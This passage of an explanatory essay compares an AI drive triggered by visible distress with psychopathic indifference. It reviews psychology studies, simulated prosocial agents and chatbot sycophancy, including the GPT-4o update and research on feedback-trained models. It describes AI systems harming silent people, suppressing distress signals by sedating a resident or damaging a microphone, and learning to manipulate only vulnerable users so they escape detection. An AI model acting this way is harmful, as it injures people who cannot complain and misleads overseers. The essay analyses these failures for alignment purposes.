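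People who are more sensitive to distress cues therefore seem more likely to help someone they have never seen. The learning view would predict this. Someone who finds fearful faces especially unpleasant should learn a stronger aversion to the suffering behind them, and that aversion might extend to patients he only reads about. Byrnes could give a similar explanation, in which a more sensitive drive makes it more rewarding to imagine that a sick stranger has recovered.

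But a correlation among 39 people can't establish this. The researchers tested donors after they had given a kidney, and donating, or hearing from a grateful recipient, could have changed how they respond to faces. Something else, such as an unusually strong interest in other people, could have caused both the sensitivity and the donation. People who agree to spend hours in a brain scanner for research may also differ from other donors.

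Even if sensitivity to cues contributes to donation, it can't be enough on its own. If 300 of 260 million American adults donated in a given year, and all of them came from the tenth of the population most sensitive to fear, only about 1 in 87,000 people in that tenth would donate. The rest are about as sensitive but don't donate, perhaps because they never thought of it, have young children or are afraid of surgery. Donors also know that a patient is suffering from kidney failure, usually because somebody has told them, so their generosity is weak evidence of how people respond to harms that nobody has described to them.

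Designers can conclude at most that a strong response to fearful faces doesn't seem to prevent concern for absent people. It may well help, but to test that, researchers would have to change how strongly people respond to distress, for example through training, and then see whether they became more careful about victims who show no distress.

### The experiment that is missing

In most of these studies, the participants watched someone else cause harm or decided whether to help, but a drive of the kind Blair describes is supposed to stop people from causing harm themselves. A later study by Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, *The early emergence of guilt-motivated prosocial behavior*, came closer to testing this. It varied whether a mishap harmed someone and whether the child had caused it, with 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. Three-year-olds did the most to put things right when they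 had caused the mishap and it had harmed someone. However, the study didn't vary whether the victim showed distress.

Molly Crockett and her colleagues (2014) came close to testing this with adults. Participants could earn extra money by having a stranger in another room receive more electric shocks. They never saw or heard the stranger, but they had felt such shocks themselves. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger pain than to spare themselves the same pain. This is some of the best evidence for the situation view, since seeing a number of shocks on a screen was enough to make people hold back. But the researchers carried out only one of each participant's choices, at the end, so no participant experienced hurting a quiet person again and again, which is how the robot might lose its aversion.

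A better test would let participants hurt somebody repeatedly, or believe they were doing so. Each round, they would choose whether to earn money by giving a volunteer a brief pain. An actor could play the volunteer, as in Batson's experiments, so that nobody really got hurt. Everyone would learn at the start that the volunteer felt every shock and had agreed to keep quiet in some versions. The researchers would then watch whether the participants' reluctance lasted. Four versions would help to separate the views:

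| What the participant sees | Simple drive that learns from cries | Predictor that learns only from victims in view | Situation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer on camera who winces | Reluctance lasts | Reluctance lasts | Reluctance lasts |
| A volunteer on camera who keeps a blank face | Fades | Fades | Lasts |
| No camera | Fades | Lasts | Lasts |
| No camera, and a pain too small to notice for each of 1,000 volunteers | Hardly any to begin with | Hardly any to begin with | Weak, unless participants add up the pain |

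The comparison between a blank face and no camera matters most for Byrnes's account, because reluctance might fade faster when the victim is visible and calm than when the victim is out of sight. The simple drive gives no reason to expect this difference.

The version with 1,000 volunteers would test the counting view. Half the participants could see only the tiny pain for each person, and the other half could also see the total. If seeing the total made people hold back, counting would have restrained them when feeling didn't. If it made no difference, the researchers could test whether a rule or a fine worked.

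The experiment would need many more rounds than the four incidents in the toddler study. Some participants would refuse to hurt the volunteer at all, so the researchers would have to make some rounds compulsory.

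## How the gap compares with psychopathic indifference

Suppose a care worker with strong psychopathic traits does the nursing home robot's job. While lifting a man, he wrenches the man's shoulder. The man cries out, but the worker wants his break, so he finishes the lift. The robot would have stopped at the cry. With the silent man, both the worker and the robot would finish the lift, even if they could see from the angle of his arm that something was badly wrong.

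| | Person with strong psychopathic traits | Agent with a working drive triggered by distress |
|---|---|---|
| The victim shows distress | Often carries on | Stops |
| The victim shows no distress | May know about the harm and carry on | May know about the harm and carry on |

The right-hand column describes only the simple drive. An agent that had learned to find injuries unpleasant in themselves would also stop in the bottom row, at least until that aversion faded.

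The left-hand column is a simplification too, because psychopathy is a matter of degree. Researchers often measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, an interview that gives a score from 0 to 40. According to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), people in the general population typically score 4 or 5, and the threshold for a diagnosis is 30. Many experiments on psychopathy involve prisoners who score below 30, or students who fill in a questionnaire instead of being interviewed.

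### Whether psychopathic people notice distress

Blair thought that psychopathic people respond weakly to other people's fear and sadness. If so, they may also be bad at recognising those emotions, which is easier to test. In *Deficits in facial affect recognition among antisocial populations*, Marsh and Blair (2007) combined 20 studies and found that antisocial people were worse at recognising fearful faces, and that the difficulty of reading such faces didn't fully explain this. The result fits Blair's theory, but in *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) point out that Marsh and Blair found no difference between antisocial people who were psychopathic and those who weren't. The deficit may therefore be linked to antisocial behaviour in general.

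*Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) combined 26 studies of psychopathy, with 1,376 participants in total, and found deficits in recognising several emotions from both faces and voices. These included happiness and surprise, which is odd if psychopathic people's only fault is a weak response to distress. Blair's later model can explain part of this, since in it other people's happiness helps children learn which acts are good. The tests may also partly measure something else. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) analysed 22 investigations and found only weak deficits, which were larger when participants had to answer in words.

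The deficits are small, and this matters more than which emotions they affect. The 2025 analysis combined 13 studies of adults and found an average difference of 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the more psychopathic group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Another recent review, *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, found that only 13 of 33 studies linked psychopathy to lower accuracy.

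So most psychopathic people can probably tell when somebody is frightened, and the worker who finishes the lift most likely understood the cry. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, which covers 15,016 people, reports a stronger link between psychopathy and low scores on an empathy questionnaire (a correlation of −0.31). But this link is partly true by definition, because a lack of concern for others is one of the traits that define psychopathy.

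Künecke and her colleagues measured a response that is harder to fake. They showed 261 men faces turning angry, happy or sad and recorded the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, which tends to tighten at an angry or sad face and relax at a happy one. The most psychopathic offenders reacted much like the other offenders and the men who had committed no crime. A slight frown doesn't show that someone feels concern, and the researchers left out fearful faces because this muscle doesn't respond to them reliably. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that other people's sadness has no effect at all on a psychopathic person.

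### A missing response or misdirected attention

Some researchers think that psychopathic people lack the normal emotional response to distress. Others think that they can respond but don't pay enough attention. An extra term in the formula for the simple drive makes the difference clearer:

*r* = −*w* × *a* × *D*(*x*)

Here *a* is the share of attention that goes to the distress, from 0 to 1. Suppose that finishing the lift is worth 3 to the care worker and the man's cry gives a reading of 5. If the worker has a weak response, with *w* at 0.2 and *a* at 1, finishing the lift is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so he carries on. If he has a normal response but hardly attends to the man, with *w* at 2 and *a* at 0.1, finishing is also worth 2. He behaves the same way in both cases, and a cry more than three times as strong would make him stop in either. But telling him to pay attention would help only in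 the second case, where it would raise *a* to 1 and make finishing the lift worth 3 − 10 = −7.

Some evidence supports the attention theory. When Mark Dadds and his colleagues asked children with antisocial behaviour and callous traits to look at the eyes of the faces they were shown, the children temporarily became better at recognising emotions. Gillespie, Rotshtein and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes of emotional faces*, describe this experiment and a similar result in a patient called SM, whose amygdala doesn't work properly. SM didn't look at people's eyes, but recognised fear normally when told to look at them. In their own study of 38 men at a university, those with more selfish and uncaring traits looked less at the eyes but were no worse at naming the emotion.

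However, a child who has learned to spot fear may still not mind causing it. For the attention theory to explain psychopathic indifference, paying attention has to change how people feel about someone else's distress, and preferably what they do about it.

Meffert and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing this by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched clips of hands touching or hurting each other, and as they experienced similar touches themselves. When participants simply watched, the brain areas involved in feeling such touches were less active in the offenders. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the clips, most of this difference disappeared. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that inferring empathy from brain activity alone is somewhat speculative. But *Rational, emotional, or both?*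 describes a similar pattern in behaviour. People with psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task asks them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't.

This suggests a difference in the bottom row of the table. The clips showed hands, so participants could respond to what was happening without seeing a frightened face. The psychopathic worker might be able to imagine how the silent man's shoulder felt if somebody told him to. The robot has no such ability. It could work out that the man was in pain, but that conclusion would not trigger the simple drive.

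Psychopathic people may also avoid distress because it bothers them. Hedrih (2026), in *When made to feel sad, men with psychopathic traits shift their visual focus to anger*, reports an experiment by Nastassia Riser and her colleagues with 94 men in an American jail. A neutral face and an emotional face flashed side by side, and the men then pressed a button as soon as they saw an asterisk appear where one of the faces had been. Since people react faster to things that appear where they are already looking, the men's reaction times showed which face had drawn their attention.

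At first, psychopathic traits made no difference. The men then described a time when they had felt very sad, and did the task again. This time, the more psychopathic men tended to turn their attention away from sad faces and towards angry ones. They also said that the memory had made them sad, which doesn't fit the idea that they are numb.

If this is right, some psychopathic people are more like the robot than the table suggests, since looking away from a sad face is much like muffling a cry. But these men looked at photographs of people they hadn't hurt, and the memory probably made them only mildly sad. The experiment doesn't show that psychopathic people look away from their own victims for the same reason.

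### Making distress harder to miss

In 2009, van Baardewijk and colleagues tested whether more obvious distress would make children with psychopathic traits less aggressive. The children played a game in which they could blast an opponent with loud noise. Those with more psychopathic traits were generally more aggressive, but not when the researchers made the opponent's distress especially clear. This is roughly what either theory would predict, because a strong enough cue can make up for a weak response or poor attention.

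But in *Psychopathy and aggression*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Dadds, Maretti failed to show the same thing in any of four experiments with two computer games. In three sets of results, two from university students and one from adolescents, more obvious distress seemed to make people with psychopathic traits more aggressive. Perhaps they took an opponent's distress as a sign that they were winning. So stronger cues might help some psychopathic people, but the evidence is weak, and relying on such cues would be risky.

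Training people to recognise emotions may be more promising. The 2025 analysis cites a study in which young offenders who learned to recognise anger, sadness and fear later committed less serious offences. But the offenders weren't necessarily psychopathic, and such a programme may also help by giving them more attention from adults.

### Knowing that an act is wrong

According to the table, a psychopathic person may know about a harm and be unmoved. In a small 1995 study, Blair found an apparent gap in the knowledge itself. He tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten others distinguished moral offences, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopathic offenders largely failed to do so, and they were less likely to explain that an act was wrong because it hurt somebody.

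Blair expected the psychopaths he tested to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, but they treated breaches of the rules as seriously as hitting. He suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned society's rules, perhaps because they hoped for release. If so, their answers may reflect that wish more than their understanding.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore used a version that forced participants to choose between the two kinds of wrong, which left less room for trying to make a good impression. Among 109 prisoners, the total psychopathy score didn't predict performance, although IQ and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong. That conclusion is careful, since failing to find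 a deficit doesn't prove there is none. But their study deserves more weight than Blair's because it was much larger and better designed to deal with strategic answers.

A prisoner who sorts acts correctly may still not care about them. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe the overall evidence as showing a puzzling split between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. The robot could have the same split. If its training included medical textbooks and criminal law, it could explain why nobody should wrench a silent man's shoulder, but the simple drive would give it no reason to stop.

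### Harm described in words

Most of these studies don't separate the harm from the victim's distress. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, wrote stories that separated the two. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you, and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. In two of the four versions, he sees the rock coming and cries out. In the other two, he has already walked past and doesn't notice it coming. In each pair, the rock knocks him unconscious in one version and just misses in the other, because you deliberately aimed wide.

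Cardinale and Marsh ran the experiment twice, with 39 people and then 51, mostly women from Georgetown University and the surrounding area. Each time, they split participants into a more psychopathic and a less psychopathic half. The table compares the participants' judgements with what the simple drive would do if the thrower saw the same events.

| What happens to the stranger | Less psychopathic half | More psychopathic half | Simple drive |
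|---|---|---|---|
| He cries out and the rock hits him | Worse than a miss he doesn't notice | Worse than a miss he doesn't notice | Punishment |
| The rock hits him from behind without warning | Worse than a miss he doesn't notice | Worse than a miss he doesn't notice | No punishment |
| He cries out but the rock misses | Worse than a miss he doesn't notice | About the same as a miss he doesn't notice | Punishment |

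The more psychopathic participants condemned causing an injury without a distress cue, but not causing fear without an injury. An AI drive triggered by signs of suffering would respond to the fear and miss the injury. On this evidence, the two kinds of indifference are closer to opposites than the first table implies, at least when people are judging actions rather than acting themselves.

Cardinale and Marsh think that the more psychopathic participants relied on rules. Everyone learns that injuring people is wrong, but the rule against frightening them is less familiar. *When psychopathy impairs moral judgments* (Marsh and Cardinale, 2012) and other brain research fit this explanation. They suggest that highly psychopathic people rely more on frontal areas used in abstract reasoning, while less psychopathic people rely more on the amygdala. Highly psychopathic people may also fail to see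 why fear is bad. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but didn't understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he had imagined himself in their place, as Smith recommends, he would have wrongly concluded that their fear wasn't unpleasant.

In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking*, Deming, Dargis and colleagues (2020) also found that some areas of psychopathic offenders' brains were less active when they worked out how a frightened person felt, but not when the person felt other emotions. People with psychopathy may have trouble recognising many emotions in faces, as Dawel and her colleagues found, but their trouble understanding what is bad about an emotion may mainly concern fear.

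The rock experiments are suggestive, but few of the participants were probably clinical psychopaths. The difference appeared only when Cardinale and Marsh split participants into halves by psychopathy score. Across the full range of scores, psychopathy didn't reliably predict how people judged any one type of story. In the second experiment, the difference between the halves in how they judged causing fear also just missed the usual threshold for significance. And participants thought the man hit from behind would feel some fear, rating it at about 4 out of 7, perhaps because they imagined him waking up.

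The stories also measured only what people thought was acceptable. Participants who were more willing to accept causing fear also reported more planned aggression, such as bullying or using force to get money (a correlation of 0.44). But Cardinale and Marsh suggest that recognising an act as wrong isn't enough to stop a psychopathic person who stands to gain from it. He might condemn throwing a rock at an unsuspecting man and still throw one. In that case, the bottom row of the first table would still describe his behaviour correctly, though researchers haven't tested this directly by letting psychopathic people hurt victims who show no distress.

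### What a test of visible suffering would miss

Suppose the nursing home has 100 residents, each with a stiff shoulder that will tear if a lift continues. When something hurts, 70 of them cry out and 30 can't. The care worker ignores half the cries, so he would tear 35 shoulders among the residents who cry out and all 30 among those who can't, or 65 in total. The robot stops at every cry, so it would injure only the 30 residents who can't cry out.

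An inspector who watched how the worker and the robot responded to visible suffering would see the worker ignore 35 cries and the robot ignore none. She would fail the worker and give the robot a perfect score. Complaints wouldn't correct her mistake, because the robot injured only people who can't cry out, and many of them can't complain later either.

The robot is safer than the worker here, since it injures fewer than half as many people. The danger is that the home might trust the robot's perfect score and give it the frailest residents, who need the gentlest handling and are often the least able to show pain. With 100 residents who can't cry out, the robot would tear 100 shoulders, as many as the worker would.

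To detect the robot's failure, the inspector would have to include silent residents and check their shoulders, or put a silent dummy with strain sensors in the bed. The dummy would be a better test if the robot couldn't tell it from a person. But it wouldn't distinguish the robot from the worker, because both would fail. She would need both kinds of test to find out what was wrong with each of them and choose a suitable remedy.

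The worker might improve if he had to look at residents' faces, or if a colleague reminded him to imagine how they felt. Louder cries might help too, though Maretti's results are discouraging. None of this would help the robot with the silent man, because he doesn't cry out at all. The home could fit a sensor that sounds an alarm when a resident's joint is under too much strain, and train the robot to avoid setting it off. But the alarm would be a new measure of harm, and would protect people only from strained joints.

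### Impulsiveness and learning from punishment

Psychopathy includes other traits besides a lack of response to distress, and *The anatomy of empathy* lists impulsivity among them. An impulsive worker may lose his temper in front of witnesses or steal from a resident's drawer, and be dismissed for it. The simple drive doesn't make an agent impulsive, so the robot could be patient, punctual and polite and still go on tearing silent residents' shoulders for years.

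Impulsivity also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the second rock experiment, accepting other people's fear was most clearly linked to the part of the psychopathy questionnaire about impulsive and antisocial traits (a correlation of 0.38). Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, found that egocentric people tended to be less anxious, while people with antisocial traits tended to be more anxious. Callous traits predicted worse recognition of fear among violent offenders. A single fault is unlikely to explain all of these findings.

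Psychopathic people also tend to learn poorly from punishment. In studies that Cardinale and Marsh describe, psychopathic participants sweated less than others while waiting for something painful, even though they disliked the pain itself, and were worse at learning to avoid responses that led to punishment. On Blair's later account, this is part of the same problem, because a child who learns little from unpleasant results will also learn little from making a playmate cry.

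An agent with the simple drive could be an excellent learner. Suppose staff reprimand both the worker and the robot every time they find a torn shoulder. If the robot's learning rate in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is 0.1 and the worker's is 0.02, then after seven reprimands the robot's learned aversion would reach 52% of full strength and the worker's 13%. Reprimands of the kind Prinz describes would therefore work better on the robot than on the worker, if staff found the injuries.

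But a fast learner may also unlearn quickly. If both started with a full aversion to wrenching shoulders, 12 silent residents would again be enough to make the robot carry on, while the worker would still have 78% of his aversion. People may not unlearn at the same rate as they learn, so the worker's figure is only illustrative.

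## Whether AI systems trained on visible reactions have the same gap

Nobody has built the nursing home robot, but researchers have built simple simulated agents that learn to look after each other, some by reading signals that work like facial expressions. Companies have also trained chatbots partly on how users react to them. Both kinds of system can miss harm that nobody expresses, though not always in the way the simple drive does.

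### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Capuchin monkeys will pass food through a wire mesh to a monkey that has none. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated this with two agents, a possessor that can reach food and a partner that can't. At each step, the possessor either eats or passes the food across. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

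The agents are homeostatic, meaning that they earn reward by keeping an internal state near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. If *N* is an agent's need, a measure of how far it is from the target, then

*r* = *β* × (*N* before − *N* after)

where *β* is a positive constant. Eating when hungry reduces *N*, so it earns a reward.

Possessors driven only by their own need hardly ever shared food. Those that could see the partner's energy level but didn't count its need as their own hardly ever shared either, even though the partner's starvation ended the run for them too. Sharing began only when Yoshida and Man counted half of the partner's need as the possessor's own. Of these possessors, the ones that couldn't see how hungry the partner was handed over food constantly, while the ones that could see it tended to pass food when the partner's energy was low.

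The result held in two larger environments. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-square corridor for a partner stuck at the other. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and either could have an accident that left it too weak to move until the other fed it. In one run, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner and got it moving again.

So far the simulator had supplied the partner's true energy level, so the shared need tracked the harm itself and did not depend on a facial expression. Yoshida and Man then removed this information in the food-sharing and corridor environments. Each agent now displayed five numbers, a crude facial expression that a fixed formula produced from its energy level. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expression, then used the same method to read the partner. The table shows the average number of steps both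 agents survived in the corridor over 20 runs.

| Possessor | After learning to read its own expressions | With a random, untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression but doesn't share its need | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares the partner's need but can't see its expression when choosing | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

An agent in the corridor uses 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ends if its energy falls below −1. A partner that starts at the target of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Possessors that could read the partner's face but didn't share its need kept it alive barely longer than if it had never eaten. They resemble the robot that works out that the silent man is in pain but finishes the lift anyway.

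### A partner with a still or unfamiliar face

In these experiments, the partner's expression changed whenever its energy did. Yoshida and Man didn't test a partner whose face stayed still, but their reward formula suggests what would happen.

In the corridor, need is energy squared and *β* is 100. Suppose the partner's energy is −0.5, the possessor's is −0.2, and a portion of food adds 0.1. Passing the food reduces the partner's need from 0.25 to 0.16, which gives the possessor a reward of 100 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5. Eating it reduces the possessor's own need from 0.04 to 0.01, which gives a reward of 3. A possessor that looks one step ahead will therefore pass the food.

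If the partner's face doesn't move, the possessor's estimate of the partner's need stays the same after the partner eats. Passing the food then earns no reward, so the possessor eats it. This happens whether the partner's face is stuck in calm or in agony, because the reward depends on the change in estimated need.

A partner that can't show hunger might be better off, at least for a while, with a possessor that can't see it. If that possessor stopped learning after training, it would presumably keep sharing food, because it never used the partner's face to decide when to share. A possessor that had learned to share more precisely, passing food only to a partner that looked hungry, would see a calm face and eat the food itself. If both possessors kept learning, neither would be rewarded for feeding this partner, and the one that can't see should gradually stop sharing too.

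Another problem arises when the partner is built differently from the agent that has the drive. Yoshida and Man gave both of their agents the same formula for turning energy into expressions, because they assumed that members of a species express themselves in similar ways. An agent that reads others by analogy with itself will misread a face that works differently, as people misread a dolphin, whose jaw curves like a smile however the animal feels.

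The untrained readers interpreted expressions at random, so they give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the corridor, possessors that shared the partner's need still kept the partner alive much longer than those that didn't, though results varied widely between runs. In the food-sharing environment, a random reader gave no such benefit. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps a wrong reading is sometimes good enough if it changes when the partner eats, but if it changes in the wrong direction, the possessor will earn a reward for letting the partner starve.

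### Concern that doesn't depend on a face

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had two active inference agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing any faces. An active inference agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to satisfy its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. In the game, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

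The agent studies its partner's past choices to infer hidden traits, such as how readily the partner returns a favour and how much it cares about others. A separate number, *λ*, sets how much the partner's points matter to the agent:

value = (1 − *λ*) × own points + *λ* × partner's points

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and the agent is sure its partner will defect. Cooperating is worth (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 5) = 3, while defecting is worth (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 1) = 1, so the agent cooperates and gets nothing. In one test, an agent with this setting predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly and still cooperated, losing 5 to 0 in round after round.

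Agents that modelled their partners almost never cooperated with each other when *λ* was 0, but cooperated in 95% of rounds when it was 0.6. Like Yoshida and Man's experiments, this suggests that an agent can understand its partner very well and still have no reason to help.

An agent of this kind should protect a silent partner better than the simple drive would, because it gives a 5-point loss the same weight whether or not the partner screams. But Albarracin and colleagues wrote the partner's points into the agent, and nobody can give the nursing home robot a table of every injury to the silent man and how bad each is for him. The robot could try to infer this from his past choices, but he may have had few chances to choose. The game also has only two players, so the agent ignores harm to anyone else.

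### How optimisation makes the gap worse

Suppose an AI that manages a chain of nursing homes has to cut costs. It can cancel one resident's physiotherapy, which would cause him 5 units of distress, and he would complain. Or it can buy a cheaper cleaning fluid whose fumes would do 0.1 units of harm to each of 1,000 residents, a total of 100 units, without any of them noticing. With the simple drive and *w* at 2, cancelling the physiotherapy scores −(2 × 5) = −10 and buying the fluid scores −(2 × 0) = 0. The AI therefore buys the fluid, which does 100 units of harm instead of 5.

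If the AI had tossed a coin instead, it would have done 52.5 units of harm on average. In this case the residents would be better off if the AI had no drive. The drive steers the AI towards harm it can't detect, as it did when the robot gave away the absent woman's painkiller.

A more capable AI can make this worse, even if it is just as caring, because it considers more plans. If one in every 1,000 ways of cutting costs hides its harm completely, an AI that looks at 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an AI that looks at 5,000 has about a 99% chance. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with visible distress as the measure.

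A drive triggered by distress can still be better than nothing, because plans that make one resident cry out often injure silent residents too. A gentler way of lifting people would protect both, and an AI that searched widely for a method that nobody complained about might well find it. The problem is plans that harm people without drawing complaints. Designers can't easily tell in advance how many such plans there are, partly because there are no complaints to alert them.

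### Removing the signal

People also avoid signs of need. For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances to a supermarket before Christmas. When the ringers said "please give", many more shoppers gave, but many others avoided the ringers. The researchers think people know that empathy would make them donate, so they avoid whatever would arouse it. Someone who looks away from a beggar does much the same.

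An agent that suppresses signs of distress, unlike one that only looks away, also keeps the person from getting help from someone else. Suppose a resident with an infected tooth is crying, and a robot's distress detector reads 5. Doing nothing scores −10. Finding the infection and getting it treated would stop the crying and score −4 for the effort involved. A sedative would also stop the crying but take less effort, scoring −1. The robot therefore sedates him, and the night nurse, who would have come if she had heard him, doesn't come.

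Yoshida and Man's possessor could change its partner's face only by feeding it. A robot in a real building would have many other ways to reduce the distress it detects. If its designers banned it from giving sedatives, it might move the resident to a room with thicker walls, teach him that complaining doesn't help, or even damage its own microphone. Designers can forbid each of these tricks once they have thought of it, but the robot would still be rewarded for finding another.

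### How chatbots learn from ratings

To make a chatbot, developers train a model on a huge amount of text and then train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one method for this further training. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

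Training on user ratings resembles a drive triggered by signs of suffering because ratings include only the reactions that people register. If an answer leads a user into debt next year, or hurts his sister, who never sees the chat, he has no reason to click thumbs-down today.

A thumbs-down is a small complaint, so it works somewhat like a distress cue, but a thumbs-up records approval, which has no counterpart in the simple drive. An agent with that drive has nothing more to gain once it can see nobody suffering, while a model rewarded for approval can keep trying to please people who were already content, like the robot that stays to chat with the cheerful resident while somebody else waits.

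Chatbots also learn from sources that don't depend on users' reactions. Human writing describes many victims who suffer in silence or far away, so a chatbot can learn from it how leaded petrol harmed children. Companies also train models on written principles, which can include considering people outside the conversation. A chatbot can therefore know about a harm nobody has complained of and have some training to avoid it. How much this affects its behaviour depends on what else its training rewards.

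### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

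OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse. In the two-part formula for the robot, this is like raising *w*, the weight on visible reactions, relative to *v*, the weight on estimated harm. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but they didn't prevent it. OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the change came from user feedback, so the case is limited evidence of that feedback's effect.

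OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The inspector who judged the robot by residents' cries made a similar mistake, because she relied on the same kind of signal the robot had learned from.

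In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). In the same post, the company promised changes to training and more safeguards for honesty, and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a harm affecting one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people a week, and few of them might ever connect it with something a chatbot said.

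Researchers have seen a version of this problem in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. That selectivity makes the manipulation hard to detect, and a robot that learns which residents can't cry out would be equally hard to catch.

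### What users of Claude rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for exchanges that could leave users holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote whole romantic conversations for users to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

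In the researchers' sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. If users had noticed the risk and disliked it, the share should have been lower.

Where harm seemed to have actually happened, users tended to rate Claude higher if they didn't recognise the harm than if they did. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave far fewer and often said they regretted what they had done. In the larger set of conversations, some users who had sent messages Claude drafted told it afterwards "it wasn't me". People who came to believe in a conspiracy were more likely to thank Claude for opening their eyes.

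The method accounts for part of this pattern. The classifiers often identified actions against a user's values by the user's expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. But these problems don't explain why people with newly acquired false beliefs were more satisfied than average.

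Users' apparent preference for such answers affects training only if the reward reflects it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and collected 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from larger and larger batches. If the model scored answers the way users appear to, larger batches should have led to more harmful selections. The rate of harmful selections neither rose nor fell much.

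Selection didn't make the problem much worse, which is mildly reassuring, but it didn't reduce it much either, even though the preference model's training was supposed to favour harmless answers. The test was limited because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, and because choosing the best of 32 answers is a much weaker form of optimisation than training a model on the reward.

### Quarrels with people who aren't there

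When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person usually isn't there to correct the user's account or rate the advice. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude called absent partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided the blame in percentages and told users to end the relationship. Some of those partners may have been abusive, and a user in danger might need to be told so, but Claude had heard only the user's side.

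Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which people described a quarrel and asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Across a wider range of requests for advice, the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

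To test how such approval affects people, the researchers had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right, and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger in two other experiments, which used imaginary quarrels.

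Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. In an earlier report on part of this work, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. The sycophantic version was also less likely to mention the other person or suggest how she might see things. A model trained only on these ratings would therefore learn to leave her out.

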